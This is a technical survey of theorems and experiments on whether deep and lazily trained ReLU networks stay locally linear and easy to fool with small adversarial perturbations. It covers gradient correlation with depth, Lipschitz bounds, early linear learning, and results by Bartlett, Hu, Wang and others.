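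A network that has lost the differences between its inputs is also hard to train. Jakub and Nica trained 45 architectures for one pass through the data on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten times each. The architectures with the smallest predicted angles at initialisation tended to have the lowest test accuracy. A similar collapse occurs in the lazy regime. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) explain in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that the predictor learned by an infinitely wide network stops depending on the data as depth goes to infinity. They show that matching the depth and the training time to the size of the dataset avoids this.

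### Gradients drift apart while outputs converge

Depth also works against local linearity, because the gradients at two inputs become less alike as the outputs at those inputs become more alike.

Of the units in a wide layer that are on at x, a fraction θ/π are off at y. The gradient at each input is a sum over paths through units that are on, and the two gradients share only the paths whose units are on at both inputs. In the wide limit, the correlation between the gradients is therefore the product

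(1 − θ₀/π)(1 − θ₁/π) ⋯ (1 − θ_(ℓ−1)/π),

where each θ is the angle between the two signals as they enter a layer. For an initial angle of 0.01, the correlation is about 0.98 after 6 layers and 0.74 after 100. (It would be 0.73 if the angle did not shrink at all.) After 6 layers the gradient has changed by about a fifth of its length, as in the earlier count, and after 100 layers by about 72%. At the same depth of 100, the correlation between the two outputs is still above 0.9999.

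Inserting the formula for θ_ℓ gives a simple approximation for small angles:

correlation between gradients ≈ (1 + ℓθ₀/(3π))^(−3).

The correlation between the gradients at two inputs depends only on the product of the network's depth and the angle between the inputs, so a network with twice as many layers reaches the same correlation at half the angle. The near-linear region therefore shrinks as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. The gradient changes by half its length at an angle of about 0.43/ℓ. For an input with 10,000 dimensions and norm 100, this angle corresponds to a distance of about 7 for 6 layers, 2 for 20 layers and 0.4 for 100 layers. The average distance to an output flip, as predicted from the gradient, is 0.8 at every depth. Measurements on untrained residual networks show a similar inverse relation between depth and the size of the near-linear region.

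This calculation assumes very wide layers and a direction chosen independently of the weights. Unlike the proofs for fixed depth, it does not bound how much the gradient can change in the worst direction.

The calculation extends to a step along the gradient if the network is infinitely wide. The output is then a Gaussian process, so one can compute its average value after the step, given the output and gradient at the starting point. For small steps, the average drop in the output equals the drop the gradient predicts times the same correlation. With d = 10,000, a step of length 1 achieves about 98% of the predicted drop in a 6-layer network and 74% in a 100-layer one.

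Lengthening the step increases the drop only up to a point, because the correlation keeps falling. By this calculation, the largest drop from one gradient step is about 1.4√d/ℓ, in units where a typical output has size 1. With d = 10,000, it is 1.4 at 100 layers, enough to flip the sign in about 84% of networks. At 1,000 layers it is 0.14, enough in only about 11%. A single gradient step therefore stops working reliably at a depth of about √d.

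### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied the same loss of correlation because it makes deep networks hard to train. They began with networks that had one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, like Brownian motion. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradients at neighbouring inputs were almost uncorrelated.

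They proved that the correlation between gradients falls as 1/2^ℓ for "typical" pairs of inputs. A pair is typical if half of the units in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as if coin flips decided which units are on. This agrees with the product formula, which gives a factor of ½ for two signals at right angles (θ = π/2).

In a plain ReLU network, however, the signals do not stay at right angles. For two inputs that start at right angles, the product after ten layers is about 0.034. If the signals stayed at right angles, it would be 1/2^10, or about 0.001. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018) also states that typical pairs are common in networks with batch normalisation but not in networks without it. Balduzzi and colleagues found that a quarter of the units were on for both inputs on average with batch normalisation, while without it the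 share rose with depth.

A network can still have adversarial examples when its gradients look like white noise on a coarse grid. The experiment's 256 inputs are much farther apart than the length of an adversarial step, and local linearity concerns only behaviour within that step.

### Normalisation, skip connections, biases and weight scale

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's weighted sum so that it has mean zero and variance one over a batch of inputs. The shift removes the common part that ReLU layers add to every signal, so small angles between signals grow with depth instead of shrinking. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* gives a formula for the correlation between two signals after a ReLU layer once their means have been removed. Expanding it for small angles shows that each layer multiplies the angle by √(π/(π − 1)) ≈ 1.21. At that rate, an angle of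 0.01 would grow about a hundredfold over 24 layers.

The input gradient grows at the same rate, so in a random network with 24 normalised layers, a step of about 0.008 should be enough where a plain network needs 0.8. Over this step, the angle stays small until the last few layers, and by the same rough calculation the gradient changes by less than a fifth of its length. The network would therefore still be locally linear over this step, and far easier to fool than the plain network. This estimate assumes wide layers, random weights and a large batch of inputs at right angles to each other.

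Skip connections slow the loss of correlation because part of each signal bypasses the ReLUs. In a simple residual network without normalisation, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the correlation for typical pairs falls as (¾)^ℓ instead of (½)^ℓ. For a general angle, the factor for each layer becomes 1 − θ/(2π), so each layer removes half as large a share of the correlation as it would without skip connections. Multiplying each layer's contribution by a small number β, as designers often do, slows the loss further. For 100 layers with batch normalisation, Balduzzi and colleagues' model predicts a correlation of 0.7 for typical pairs when β = 0.1, and 0.1 when β = 1. If each layer's share of the signal's variance is 1/ℓ, the correlation tends to 1/√e ≈ 0.61 as depth increases, instead of falling to zero.

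Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to make a network of any depth exactly linear at initialisation, by pairing units that receive opposite inputs and have opposite outgoing weights. Since max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, each layer computes a linear function until training breaks the symmetry within the pairs. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with this "looks linear" initialisation trained about as well as residual networks at depths of up to 198 layers. Ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth did worse than a linear model. An adversarial perturbation could flip the output of a looks-linear network with random Gaussian weights as easily as that of any random linear function, whatever the network's depth.

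The scale of the weights matters only in a network with biases. A bias adds the same number for every input, so biases that are large compared with the weighted sums make the signals from different inputs more similar and give the output an offset that a small perturbation may not overcome. For inputs far from the origin, the weighted sums are much larger than the biases, so the network behaves as if it had none.

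### The steepest slope anywhere

An attack on a given input depends on the gradient near that input. The Lipschitz constant bounds the slope over all inputs, so it limits how much any attack of a given size can change the network's output. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) determined how this constant grows with depth.

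They use weights with a variance of 2/k in every layer except the last, where the variance is 1. With this scaling, the gradient at a fixed input has a length of order √d at any depth, provided k is well above ℓ². The steepest slope anywhere is of order

√(d ln(eℓ)),

with matching upper and lower bounds, if there are no biases and k is at least a constant times dℓ⁶ ln(eℓ). The worst gradient is therefore longer than a typical one by a factor of only about √ln(eℓ). Apart from constants, this factor is 1 for one hidden layer, 1.7 for 6 and 2.4 for 100. The factor is the same for perturbations measured by the largest change to any single coordinate, the usual choice for images.

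These bounds also show that depth does not make a plain random network much easier to fool. For an input of norm √d, the output is typically as large as the norm of the gradient, so changing the sign of the output takes a step of length at least about 1/√ln(eℓ) in any direction.

The lower bound is closely related to the shrinking of the near-linear region. Dirksen and colleagues fix a direction and measure the slope in that direction at many points on the unit sphere. Differences in the last hidden layer determine these slopes, and they prove that these differences are clearly distinct at points about 1/ℓ apart. The sphere has room for roughly ℓ^d such points. The largest of that many Gaussian numbers is about √(2d ln ℓ) times the size of a typical one, which produces the logarithm in the formula.

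Adding biases to such a network cannot reduce its Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope, so a lower bound proved without biases still holds with them. For common bias distributions, such as a fixed Gaussian, the upper bound rises to order √d(√ℓ + √ln k). Nobody has shown whether biases can make the slope that steep.

### Between constant depth and d³ layers

Bartlett and colleagues write that they do not know how sensitivity to perturbations decreases between constant and polynomial depth. The explicit constants in their main theorem allow the depth to grow with d, but slightly more slowly than log d. Their opposite result applies from d³ layers.

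The proof by Dirksen and colleagues appears to close part of this gap. To bound the steepest slope, they show that the derivatives of the last hidden layer change little when the input moves up to about 1/ℓ² in any direction on the unit sphere, ignoring logarithmic factors. Combined with the random output layer, this should keep the gradient nearly constant over the same distance. Flipping the output takes a step of about 1/√d on the unit sphere, so one gradient step should be enough to flip it up to a depth of about d^(1/4), although they do not state this as a theorem.

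A depth of d³ is probably far more than necessary. In the infinite-width limit, the last hidden layer maps all inputs of a given norm to within an angle of about 3π/ℓ of each other. A standard bound for Gaussian processes then limits the variation of the output over the whole sphere to about √(d ln ℓ)/ℓ, in units where a typical output has size 1. The network should therefore give all inputs the same sign once its depth is well above √(d ln d). This fits the estimate that a single gradient step stops working at about √d layers. That is 100 layers for d = 10,000 and about 390 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

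*Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem* (Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright, 2020) proved a related result for finite but very wide networks. It showed that a single constant approximates the output over all inputs, and that the approximation improves with depth. No one has proved where the change happens in networks of realistic width, in which random errors accumulate from layer to layer.

The constants in the theorems for fixed depth do not show how robustness changes with depth. The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues guarantees a flip within a distance that grows as C^ℓ, where ℓ is the depth, but this distance is only an upper limit on how far an attacker has to go. If the limit is 10 for one network and 1,000 for another, both networks may still flip at a distance of 1. Showing that deeper networks are more robust would require a lower limit that rises with depth.

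Such exponential factors can come from the method of proof rather than from the networks, as happened with the Lipschitz constant. Geuchen and colleagues proved an upper bound that also grew as C^ℓ. Dirksen and colleagues, who include the same researchers, replaced the exponential with √ln(eℓ) for wide networks without biases.

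## Do deep networks learn nearly linear functions at the start of training?

Early in gradient descent, a network often learns little more than a linear function of its input. Hu, Xiao and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020). For deeper networks, the evidence comes from experiments and from theorems about very wide networks. Most of these results compare outputs on typical inputs, whereas the theorems about random networks concern the gradient near a single input. We therefore need a separate argument to determine whether early linearity makes a network easy to fool.

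### The first observation

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on two-way classification tasks, such as deciding whether a CIFAR-10 image belongs to the first five classes or the last five. They measured how much information the network's answers carry about the correct labels, and how much of that information remains once a linear classifier's answers are known. If none remains, the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's success.

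The linear classifier accounted for most of the network's success until the network matched its accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 task, the share was 80% at that point. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have accounted for only 31%, so equal accuracy alone does not explain the network's resemblance to the linear classifier. Nakkiran and colleagues warn that the network's decision boundary may still be very complex, because their measure depends only on the two classifiers' predictions on the data.

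### The theorem for two-layer networks

Hu and colleagues study the network

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x/√d),

where φ is the activation function, the coordinates of each wᵢ start as standard Gaussian numbers, and each aᵢ starts as +1 or −1. The hidden units come in pairs with identical wᵢ and opposite aᵢ, so the output is exactly zero for every input before training. Gradient descent then minimises the squared error on n examples, with labels between −1 and 1. The inputs may be Gaussian, or more generally a linear transformation of a vector with independent coordinates that are rarely large. Their norms are close to √d, and no direction dominates.

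Suppose first that training changes only the hidden weights wᵢ. The comparison is a linear model with d + 1 features,

(ζx, ν)/√d,

where ζ is the average slope of the activation function and ν multiplies a constant feature. For the ReLU, ζ = ½, and ν ≈ 0.40 if the input coordinates are uncorrelated. The linear model starts at zero and uses the same learning rate η.

For any fixed α between 0 and ¼, the theorem requires both n and k to be at least a constant times d^(1+α), and η to be well below d. With high probability, the two models then stay close at every step up to

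T = c·d log(d)/η,

where c is a constant. On the training examples, their mean squared difference is at most of order d^(−c′α), for another constant c′. On new inputs, the average of the squared difference, capped at 1, is at most of the same order plus √(log(T)/n). The labels need not have any relation to the inputs.

The condition on width is mild, since d^(1+α) is about 25,000 when d = 10,000 and α = 0.1. The theorem also describes only the early phase of training, so the network can leave the lazy regime later.

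### Why nearly orthogonal inputs lead to linear learning

The proof shows that the network's neural tangent kernel (NTK), which governs how training on one example affects the others, starts close to the kernel of a linear model. For an infinitely wide ReLU network in which only the hidden weights change, and two inputs of norm √d whose angle has cosine ρ, the NTK is

K(ρ) = ρ(¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)) ≈ ρ/4 + ρ²/(2π).

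Two independent inputs in 10,000 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with ρ about 0.01 in magnitude, so the first term is about 0.0025 and the second about 0.000016. The first term is exactly the kernel of a linear function. The second averages 1/(2πd), which is the kernel of the constant feature. An example's kernel value with itself is ½, compared with about ¼ for the linear model, but this excess affects only how an example's label changes the prediction for that same example.

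Many small errors in the entries of the n × n kernel matrix could add up, so it is not enough for each entry to be close to its linear counterpart. The quantity that matters for gradient descent is the spectral norm of the remainder, the largest factor by which the remainder can stretch a vector. Suppose d = 1,000 and n = 100,000. The linear part of the matrix has d eigenvalues of about n/(4d) = 25, while a rough calculation puts the spectral norm of the remainder at about 0.4 at most. The remainder's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is about 80, but the errors in different entries are unrelated, so they do not combine to stretch any one vector by that much.

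If the two kernel matrices differ by at most ε in spectral norm, the predictions after t steps differ by at most about ηtε/n on a typical training example. Hu and colleagues prove that ε is at most of order n/d^(1+α). The difference at the time limit T is therefore at most of order log(d)/d^α, which tends to zero as d grows. They also show that the weights move too little by step T to change the kernel much.

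The time limit is long enough for the linear model to finish learning. In the ReLU example, each step reduces the linear model's error along a typical input direction by a fraction η/(4d), so the error falls by a factor of e every 4d/η steps. After on the order of d log(d)/η steps, it has fallen by a factor that is a power of d. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the inputs vary by comparable amounts in all directions, the network follows the linear model until the linear model is close to its optimum.

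### The input's norm as an extra feature

When training also changes the output weights, the comparison model needs a feature that depends on the norm of the input. A random ReLU unit has an average output of 0.40 for an input of norm √d and 0.44 for one that is 10% longer, so training can make the network's output depend on ‖x‖ by increasing or decreasing all the output weights. For the ReLU, the extra feature simplifies to 0.40‖x‖/√d.

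Most inputs in the theorem have nearly the same norm, so the norm feature is almost constant, but it can matter for some tasks. Hu and colleagues trained a ReLU network on labels of the form ‖x‖/√d + max(0, a·x). The model with the norm feature followed the network much more closely than a model without it.

The conditions are also stricter when the average output of the activation function is not zero, as with the ReLU. The theorem for training the output weights then requires a width of at least d^(2+α), about 250 million in the earlier example, and a learning rate well below 1. This is because the kernel has a very large eigenvalue, about n/(2π) for the ReLU, corresponding to the nearly constant feature. If both layers are trained at the same rate, the linear directions have eigenvalues of only about n/(2d). The network therefore learns the best constant output about d/π times as fast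 as the linear function, or 3,200 times for d = 10,000. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes such an initial phase in linear networks with bias terms and reports similar behaviour in people.

Experiments show the linear phase at much smaller sizes than the asymptotic theorems might suggest. Hu and colleagues trained a network of width 256, with the S-shaped error function (erf) as its activation, on 20,000 Gaussian inputs with only 50 coordinates. A small random network provided the labels. The losses of the network and the linear model were indistinguishable for the first 1,000 steps, after which the linear model stopped improving and the network continued to learn. Their early predictions became closer as the input dimension d increased.

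### Four hidden layers and convolutions

Hu and colleagues explain why their theorem should extend to deeper networks, though they do not prove it. In the limit of infinite width, the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth depends only on the norms of the two inputs and their inner product. For random inputs of high dimension d, the norms are nearly equal and the inner products are nearly zero after dividing by d. One can therefore expand the kernel around these values and keep the constant and linear terms. A full proof must bound the remaining terms in spectral norm and show that the kernel of a finite network stays close to this limit during early training.

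For convolutional networks, they prove a result about the kernel but not about training. The result applies to an infinitely wide network with one convolutional layer, erf activations and no pooling. For suitable random inputs, its NTK at initialisation is close to that of a linear function if each filter covers at least about d^(1/2+2α) of the d input positions. Common filters are smaller. A 3 × 3 filter covers nine of the 1,024 positions in a 32 × 32 image, and the square root of 1,024 is 32.

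Hu and colleagues experimented with two deep networks, each with four hidden layers and erf activations. One was fully connected, with 512 units per layer, and the other was convolutional, with 256 channels per layer. Both learned to distinguish cats from horses in CIFAR-10 images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels, or 192 inputs, with 10,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. Hu and colleagues subtracted each network's initial output and used a small learning rate to make the early phase easier to observe.

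For about 1,000 steps, both networks had almost the same test loss as the linear model, and their outputs on individual test images were also close to the linear model's. Hu and colleagues split the test errors into a part that a linear function of the inputs could correct and a part that it could not. The networks began to reduce the second part only after the linear phase. On full-size MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the early agreement was again very good, but it ended sooner for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

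### Later theorems about deep networks

*Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* (2022) traces research on linear kernels to a 2010 paper by Noureddine El Karoui, which predates the NTK. El Karoui showed that many nonlinear kernel matrices become nearly linear when the number of samples is proportional to the input dimension. In *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022), Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues extended this to a class of kernels that includes the NTK of fully connected networks of any depth. They proved that, after every step of gradient descent, the kernel model and a suitable linear model make the same prediction at a random new input, in the limit. Under these conditions, an infinitely wide deep network in the lazy regime therefore learns only a linear function, however long it trains.

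This proof applies to deep networks, but not to those of ordinary width. The networks trained in the accompanying experiments had one hidden layer of 10,000 or 20,000 units. On inputs with 1,500 coordinates, their test errors closely followed those of the linear model, even though a ReLU network with two hidden layers had generated the labels.

The linear regime extends well beyond sample sizes proportional to d. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that regression with such kernels learns only the linear part of the target for sample sizes n up to about d^1.99. Quadratic terms become learnable once n is well above d². *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (2021) shows that a one-layer convolutional kernel with filters of size q needs far fewer samples, and starts to learn quadratic functions once n is well above dq. For d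 = 1,000 and q = 10, dq is 10,000, while d² is a million. This may help explain why the linear phase of the convolutional network was shorter on full-size images.

Depth also weakens the linear part of the kernel. Gu, Du and colleagues (2024) proved in *"Lossless" Compression of Deep Neural Networks* that the NTK matrix of a deep fully connected network approaches the sum of three parts when the data come from a mixture of Gaussians and n is proportional to d. One part is linear in the inputs, one has low rank and carries information about the classes, and one is a multiple of the identity matrix, which only lets the network memorise individual examples. Their formulas show how each part changes from layer to layer.

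These formulas imply that, for ReLU layers with the average output subtracted, the linear part makes up about 59% of an example's kernel value with itself in a network with one hidden layer. The share falls to 35% with two hidden layers, 12% with four and 4% with six. The network learns a typical linear direction faster than it memorises individual examples only if n/d is above about 0.7 for one hidden layer, and above about 26 for six. The linear part disappears as depth tends to infinity. St-Arnaud and colleagues show that the normalised NTK of a ReLU network then tends to ¼ for any two different inputs and to 1 for an input with itself.

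Other proofs concern deep networks whose hidden weights stay random while only the output layer is trained. *Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models* (2023) proves that their training and test errors match those of a linear model with Gaussian features. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) describes such a network as linear, with the nonlinear part of the signal acting like noise. The paper proves the resulting error formula when the network that generates the labels has the same hidden layers, and conjectures it for other cases.

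All these results depend on how the inputs are distributed. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the kernel model clearly outperforms the linear one. Its inputs have 2,000 coordinates and come from two groups, each occupying only 200 dimensions. Images seem to resemble this case. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images (n) with 3,072 numbers each (d), so n is only about d^1.35, well inside the linear regime. But Nakkiran and colleagues report that no linear classifier separates the first five classes from the last five very accurately, while an 18-layer residual network exceeds 90% accuracy.

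Recent work has concentrated on how two-layer networks leave the linear regime. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) discusses networks whose width is proportional to the number of samples. When their hidden weights are random and fixed, these networks learn only the linear component of the target. A single gradient step on the hidden weights can improve on this if the target depends on one direction of the input and has a linear component. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Hu and colleagues' direct comparison on a modern deep architecture.

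### Average agreement does not determine the gradient

Hu and colleagues point out that a network in its linear phase may differ significantly from the corresponding linear model where inputs are rare. Even where inputs are common, the two can have similar outputs but different gradients. The theorem therefore does not imply that the network is as easy to fool as a linear model, or that one gradient step is enough to fool it.

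Let w and u be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and compare the linear function w·x with

f(x) = w·x + 0.01 sin(1000 u·x).

The function f and the linear function never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the added ripple reaches 10, while the linear function has a slope of 1. At a typical input, the gradient of f therefore points almost entirely along u. A step of length 2 against this gradient lowers the output by only about 0.3, whereas a step of the same length against w would lower it by about 2.

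Two further conditions would rule this out. Suppose the outputs differ by at most ε at every point within a distance h of x, and the gradient of their difference changes at a rate of at most L per unit of distance. Their gradients at x then differ by at most

ε/h + Lh/2.

For the ripple, L is 10,000 and the bound is useless. In a random two-layer network with a smooth activation function, the gradient changes at a rate of about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. With L this small, ε = 0.01 and h = 1 would give a bound of 0.015, and the network would be locally linear near x. But the theorem of Hu and colleagues guarantees neither condition, because it bounds ε only on average and does not bound L.

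One could also compare the gradients directly by averaging the squared length of their difference over the inputs. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (2021) gives an exact formula for the average squared gradient of a two-layer ReLU network. For infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime, a rough calculation suggests that the gradients agree at typical new inputs. On a sphere of radius √d, a polynomial component of degree j has a gradient about √j times as large as the component itself when j is far below d. A difference of size 0.01 could therefore have a gradient of length 1 only if its degree were in the thousands. In the setting of Misiakiewicz and Montanari, the nonlinear part of the fit is mostly quadratic at typical inputs and has size of order √n/d, so its gradient should also be small when n is far below d².

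The outputs at the training inputs are an exception, because a kernel model that fits its data perfectly must reproduce every label, including noise that no linear function can fit. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe the fitted model as a smooth function plus a "spiky" one, which is large at the training inputs and adds almost nothing to the average error on new inputs.

### Adversarial examples without a bound on the gradient

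For Gaussian inputs, average agreement between the network and the linear model is enough to show that adversarial examples exist, even if the network's gradient is misleading. An attacker can shift every test input along the linear model's weight vector β, which doesn't depend on the input. Gaussian inputs shifted by a fixed vector of moderate length are still fairly typical, so the network should agree with the linear model at most of the shifted points too.

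Suppose that the inputs have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, that β has length 1, and that the network and the linear model differ by more than 0.1 on at most one input in a million. After each input is shifted by a length of 2 along β, in the direction that moves the linear model's output towards zero, the two models differ by more than 0.1 on at most 0.6% of inputs. The shift therefore flips the sign of the network's output on at least 85% of inputs. For d = 10,000, the shift's length is 2% of the input's norm. If the models differed by more than 0.1 on one input in a thousand before the shift, the 0.6% bound would rise to 28%, so the argument needs very close agreement.

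This works for the ripple function too, because a step along w flips its output even though a step along its own gradient may not. However, it shows only that some adversarial perturbation of this length exists. The network could have much shorter ones that the linear model does not share, so a robust linear model would not guarantee a robust network. Ruling this out requires comparing the worst-case errors of the two models. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, adversarially trained networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights have the same error under attack as a noisy linear model.

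The shift argument also requires the shifted inputs to remain typical of the data. The theorem of Hu and colleagues allows every input coordinate to be either +1 or −1, and in that case almost any small shift produces a point that never occurs in the data. Photographs pose a similar problem because they occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and a perturbation along β may move an image outside that part. If it does, agreement on photographs gives no information about the network's output at the perturbed image.

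The theorem describes only what training adds to the network, because the paired units cancel the initial output. In an ordinary network, training adds a nearly linear function to the random initial one. In a random two-layer ReLU network, about 50% of the output's mean square comes from a linear function of the input, 32% from a constant, and 18% from nonlinear terms, however large d is. The sum is therefore not close to linear over the whole data distribution unless the learned part is much larger than the initial one. It can still be locally linear near each input if the weights stay close enough to their random starting values for the earlier gradient bounds to hold.

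## Are networks still vulnerable when training moves their weights only a little?

A two-layer ReLU network that starts from ordinary random weights remains easy to fool if training barely moves those weights. Wang and colleagues proved this in 2022, and nobody appears to have published a proof for networks with more hidden layers. Their result is compatible with other theorems showing that very wide networks can become robust while staying close to initialisation, because the two kinds of result differ in how large the random initial function is compared with the function that training adds.

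### One theorem for a whole neighbourhood of networks

Wang and colleagues study the same network as Bubeck and colleagues and train only its hidden weights. These weights start as standard Gaussian numbers, so each weight vector has length about √d, and the input x has norm 1. They define the lazy regime as the set of networks in which every weight vector stays within C₀/√k of its starting value, where C₀ does not depend on d or k. Each unit's weighted sum at x can then change by at most C₀/√k, while a typical weighted sum is about 1 in size.

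Fix an input x. With probability at least 1 − γ over the initial weights, the step η∇f(x) flips the sign of the output for every network in this set at once. The size of η is C₂/‖∇f(x)‖², which makes the step's length of order 1/√d relative to the input. The width has to satisfy

max(d^2.4, C₃ log(1/γ)) ≤ k ≤ C₄ exp(d^0.24).

If the unspecified constants and log(1/γ) were 1, a network with d = 10,000 inputs would need a width of at least about 4 billion and at most about 9,100, so no width would qualify. Apart from the trivial case d = 1, some widths would qualify only once d reached about 3 million.

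A result that holds for all weights within a small distance of the initial ones also holds for the trained weights, provided that training keeps them within that distance. A result about one fixed network would not be enough, because the trained weights depend on the training data and the initial weights. The result applies whatever algorithm chose the weights, including adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training inputs at each step and the network learns from the altered versions.

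The result also extends to most inputs. For any distribution of inputs of norm 1, with probability at least 1 − 10γ, every network in the set is wrong on at least 90% of inputs either before or after a perturbation of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

### A fixed list of units that can switch

The proof again requires that the output is not large and that the gradient is not small and changes slowly. If d = k = 10,000 and C₀ = 1, and inputs have norm 100 as in the earlier examples, training changes each weighted sum by at most 0.01. The network adds up 10,000 units, each scaled by 1/√k = 0.01, so the output changes by at most 1. In general, it changes by at most C₀. If the weights could move further than order 1/√k, this bound would grow with the width.

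The gradient needs more care, because a small change in the weights can switch a ReLU on or off. A unit can switch at x only if its initial weighted sum lies within 0.01 of zero, which is true of about 80 of the 10,000 units. Training may switch any of these 80 but no others. This set depends only on the initial weights, so the proof doesn't need a union bound over all the networks that training might produce.

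Whichever of the 80 units switch, the gradient changes by at most about 0.1. The movement of the weights adds at most another C₀/√d = 0.01. The gradient's length was about 0.7 before training, so it is still at least about 0.6 afterwards.

Wang and colleagues bound how fast the gradient changes near x. They combine the grid argument of Bubeck and colleagues with a similar list of the units that some network in the set could switch at a displaced input x + δ.

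### Zeros and ones

The accompanying experiments used much smaller networks than the theorem requires. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, with 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. They resized the images to sizes between 25 and 784 pixels and used widths of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Training stopped if any weight vector moved further than C₀/√k, with C₀ between 10 and 40. Every network had a test error below 1%.

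As predicted, the smallest gradient step that flipped the network's answer, measured relative to the input's norm, fell roughly as 1/√d. At a width of 100,000, the networks with a larger C₀ needed longer steps.

A second experiment used adversarial training and moved the weights back into the allowed neighbourhood after every update. With 1,000 units and C₀ = 10, accuracy under attack dropped sharply when the perturbation reached about 5/√d of the input's norm, and slightly larger perturbations reduced it to zero. This rate agrees with the theory, but the perturbation is not small, since the threshold for full-size digits is 18% of the input's norm.

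They then fixed the perturbation at 20% of the norm and varied how far the weights could move. When the limit was below about 25/√k, accuracy under attack quickly fell to zero. Slightly above it, adversarial training produced networks that resisted the attack completely. For 1,000 units, 25/√k is about 0.8, or 3% of the length of a weight vector. A network can therefore leave the lazy regime of Wang and colleagues and become robust while its weights are still close to initialisation relative to their length.

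### What a deep version would have to control

Wang and colleagues list extending their lazy-training result to multi-layer networks as an open question, and no published theorem appears to answer it. The natural starting point is the proof by Bartlett and colleagues that deep random ReLU networks are locally linear. An extension would have to show that these networks stay locally linear after any small change to the weights in every layer.

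Changes in one layer affect the next. In the example with C₀ = 1 and 10,000 units per layer, only about 80 units can switch in the first hidden layer. That layer's output can shift by a vector of length 1, which the second weight matrix can stretch to length 2. If the second layer's weights are allowed to move as much as the first layer's, they can add at most another 1. In the worst case, this total shift of 3 would fall on the units closest to zero, and about 1,500 units in the second layer would switch.

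This worst case may never occur, but a proof has to rule it out or hold even if it does. By the same estimate, the fraction of units that can switch falls as k^(−1/3), to 1.5% for 10 million units per layer. A theorem for fixed depth and very wide layers therefore seems plausible.

Two of the methods used for random networks would not carry over directly to trained ones. Bartlett and colleagues rely on cancellation between random signs in very wide layers, and training could align those signs. A union bound over a grid of all possible weights would not work either. One layer has k² weights, so the number of grid points grows exponentially in k², while the probability of failure for a single network typically shrinks only exponentially in k.

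*Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training* (2023) proves that, if each layer's weights move only slightly, the neural tangent kernel and the gradient with respect to the weights both change little at the data points. This only partly answers the question, because an attack depends on the gradient with respect to the input, at x and at all the points around it.

### Average robustness in deep networks

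Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, do prove a bound for deep networks in the lazy regime, but for a different kind of robustness. For a network with one output, their measure is the average of

|∇f(x)·δ|,

where x comes from the data, δ is a random point in a ball of radius ε, and the weights are random too. A worst-case attack chooses δ along the gradient, which for MNIST digits changes a linear function about 35 times as much as a random δ of the same length does on average. A network can therefore score well on the average measure and still be easy to fool.

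For L layers of weights, their upper bound on the average divided by ε is of order

√(L³k/d) · exp(−k/L³) + 1/√d

under He initialisation, which uses weights with a variance of 2 over the number of inputs to the layer. For very wide networks the first term vanishes, so the bound no longer depends on the width. Under LeCun initialisation, which halves the variance, the bound is smaller by a factor of (1/√2)^(L−2). Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth improves robustness under LeCun initialisation and harms it under He initialisation.

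Under LeCun initialisation, a random network's output shrinks with depth as fast as its gradient does, so the improvement does not make the sign of the output harder to flip.

In experiments on fully connected networks for MNIST, with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384, the measure first rose and then fell as the networks became wider. It grew with depth under He initialisation and shrank with depth under LeCun initialisation. Zhu and colleagues also tried much smaller initial weights in two-layer networks, which take training out of the lazy regime, and found that the measure was far lower.

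### Perturbations that reveal the label

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, gave each one-step adversarial perturbation the label of the input it attacks. They proved that, for a two-layer ReLU network with random weights, a linear function can recover these labels from the perturbations, even though each perturbation depends on its input. For n inputs, the probability of failure is at most of order n(e^(−c₁d) + e^(−c₂k)).

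The linear function uses Bubeck and colleagues' common attack direction, (1/√k) Σ aᵢwᵢ. At a typical input, the inner product of this direction with the gradient is about ½, and a simplified calculation by Zhang and colleagues gives it a standard deviation of only 0.015 when d = k = 10,000. The attack moves against the gradient for label +1 and along it for label −1, so the sign of the perturbation's inner product with the common direction gives the label.

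The result also holds after lazy training. In the proof, the inner product starts above 1/32 and training changes it by less than that. However, the bound on the effect of switched units is 1/log k, which falls below 1/32 only when the width k exceeds about 8 × 10^13. Zhang and colleagues think the result could extend to multi-layer networks but do not prove it.

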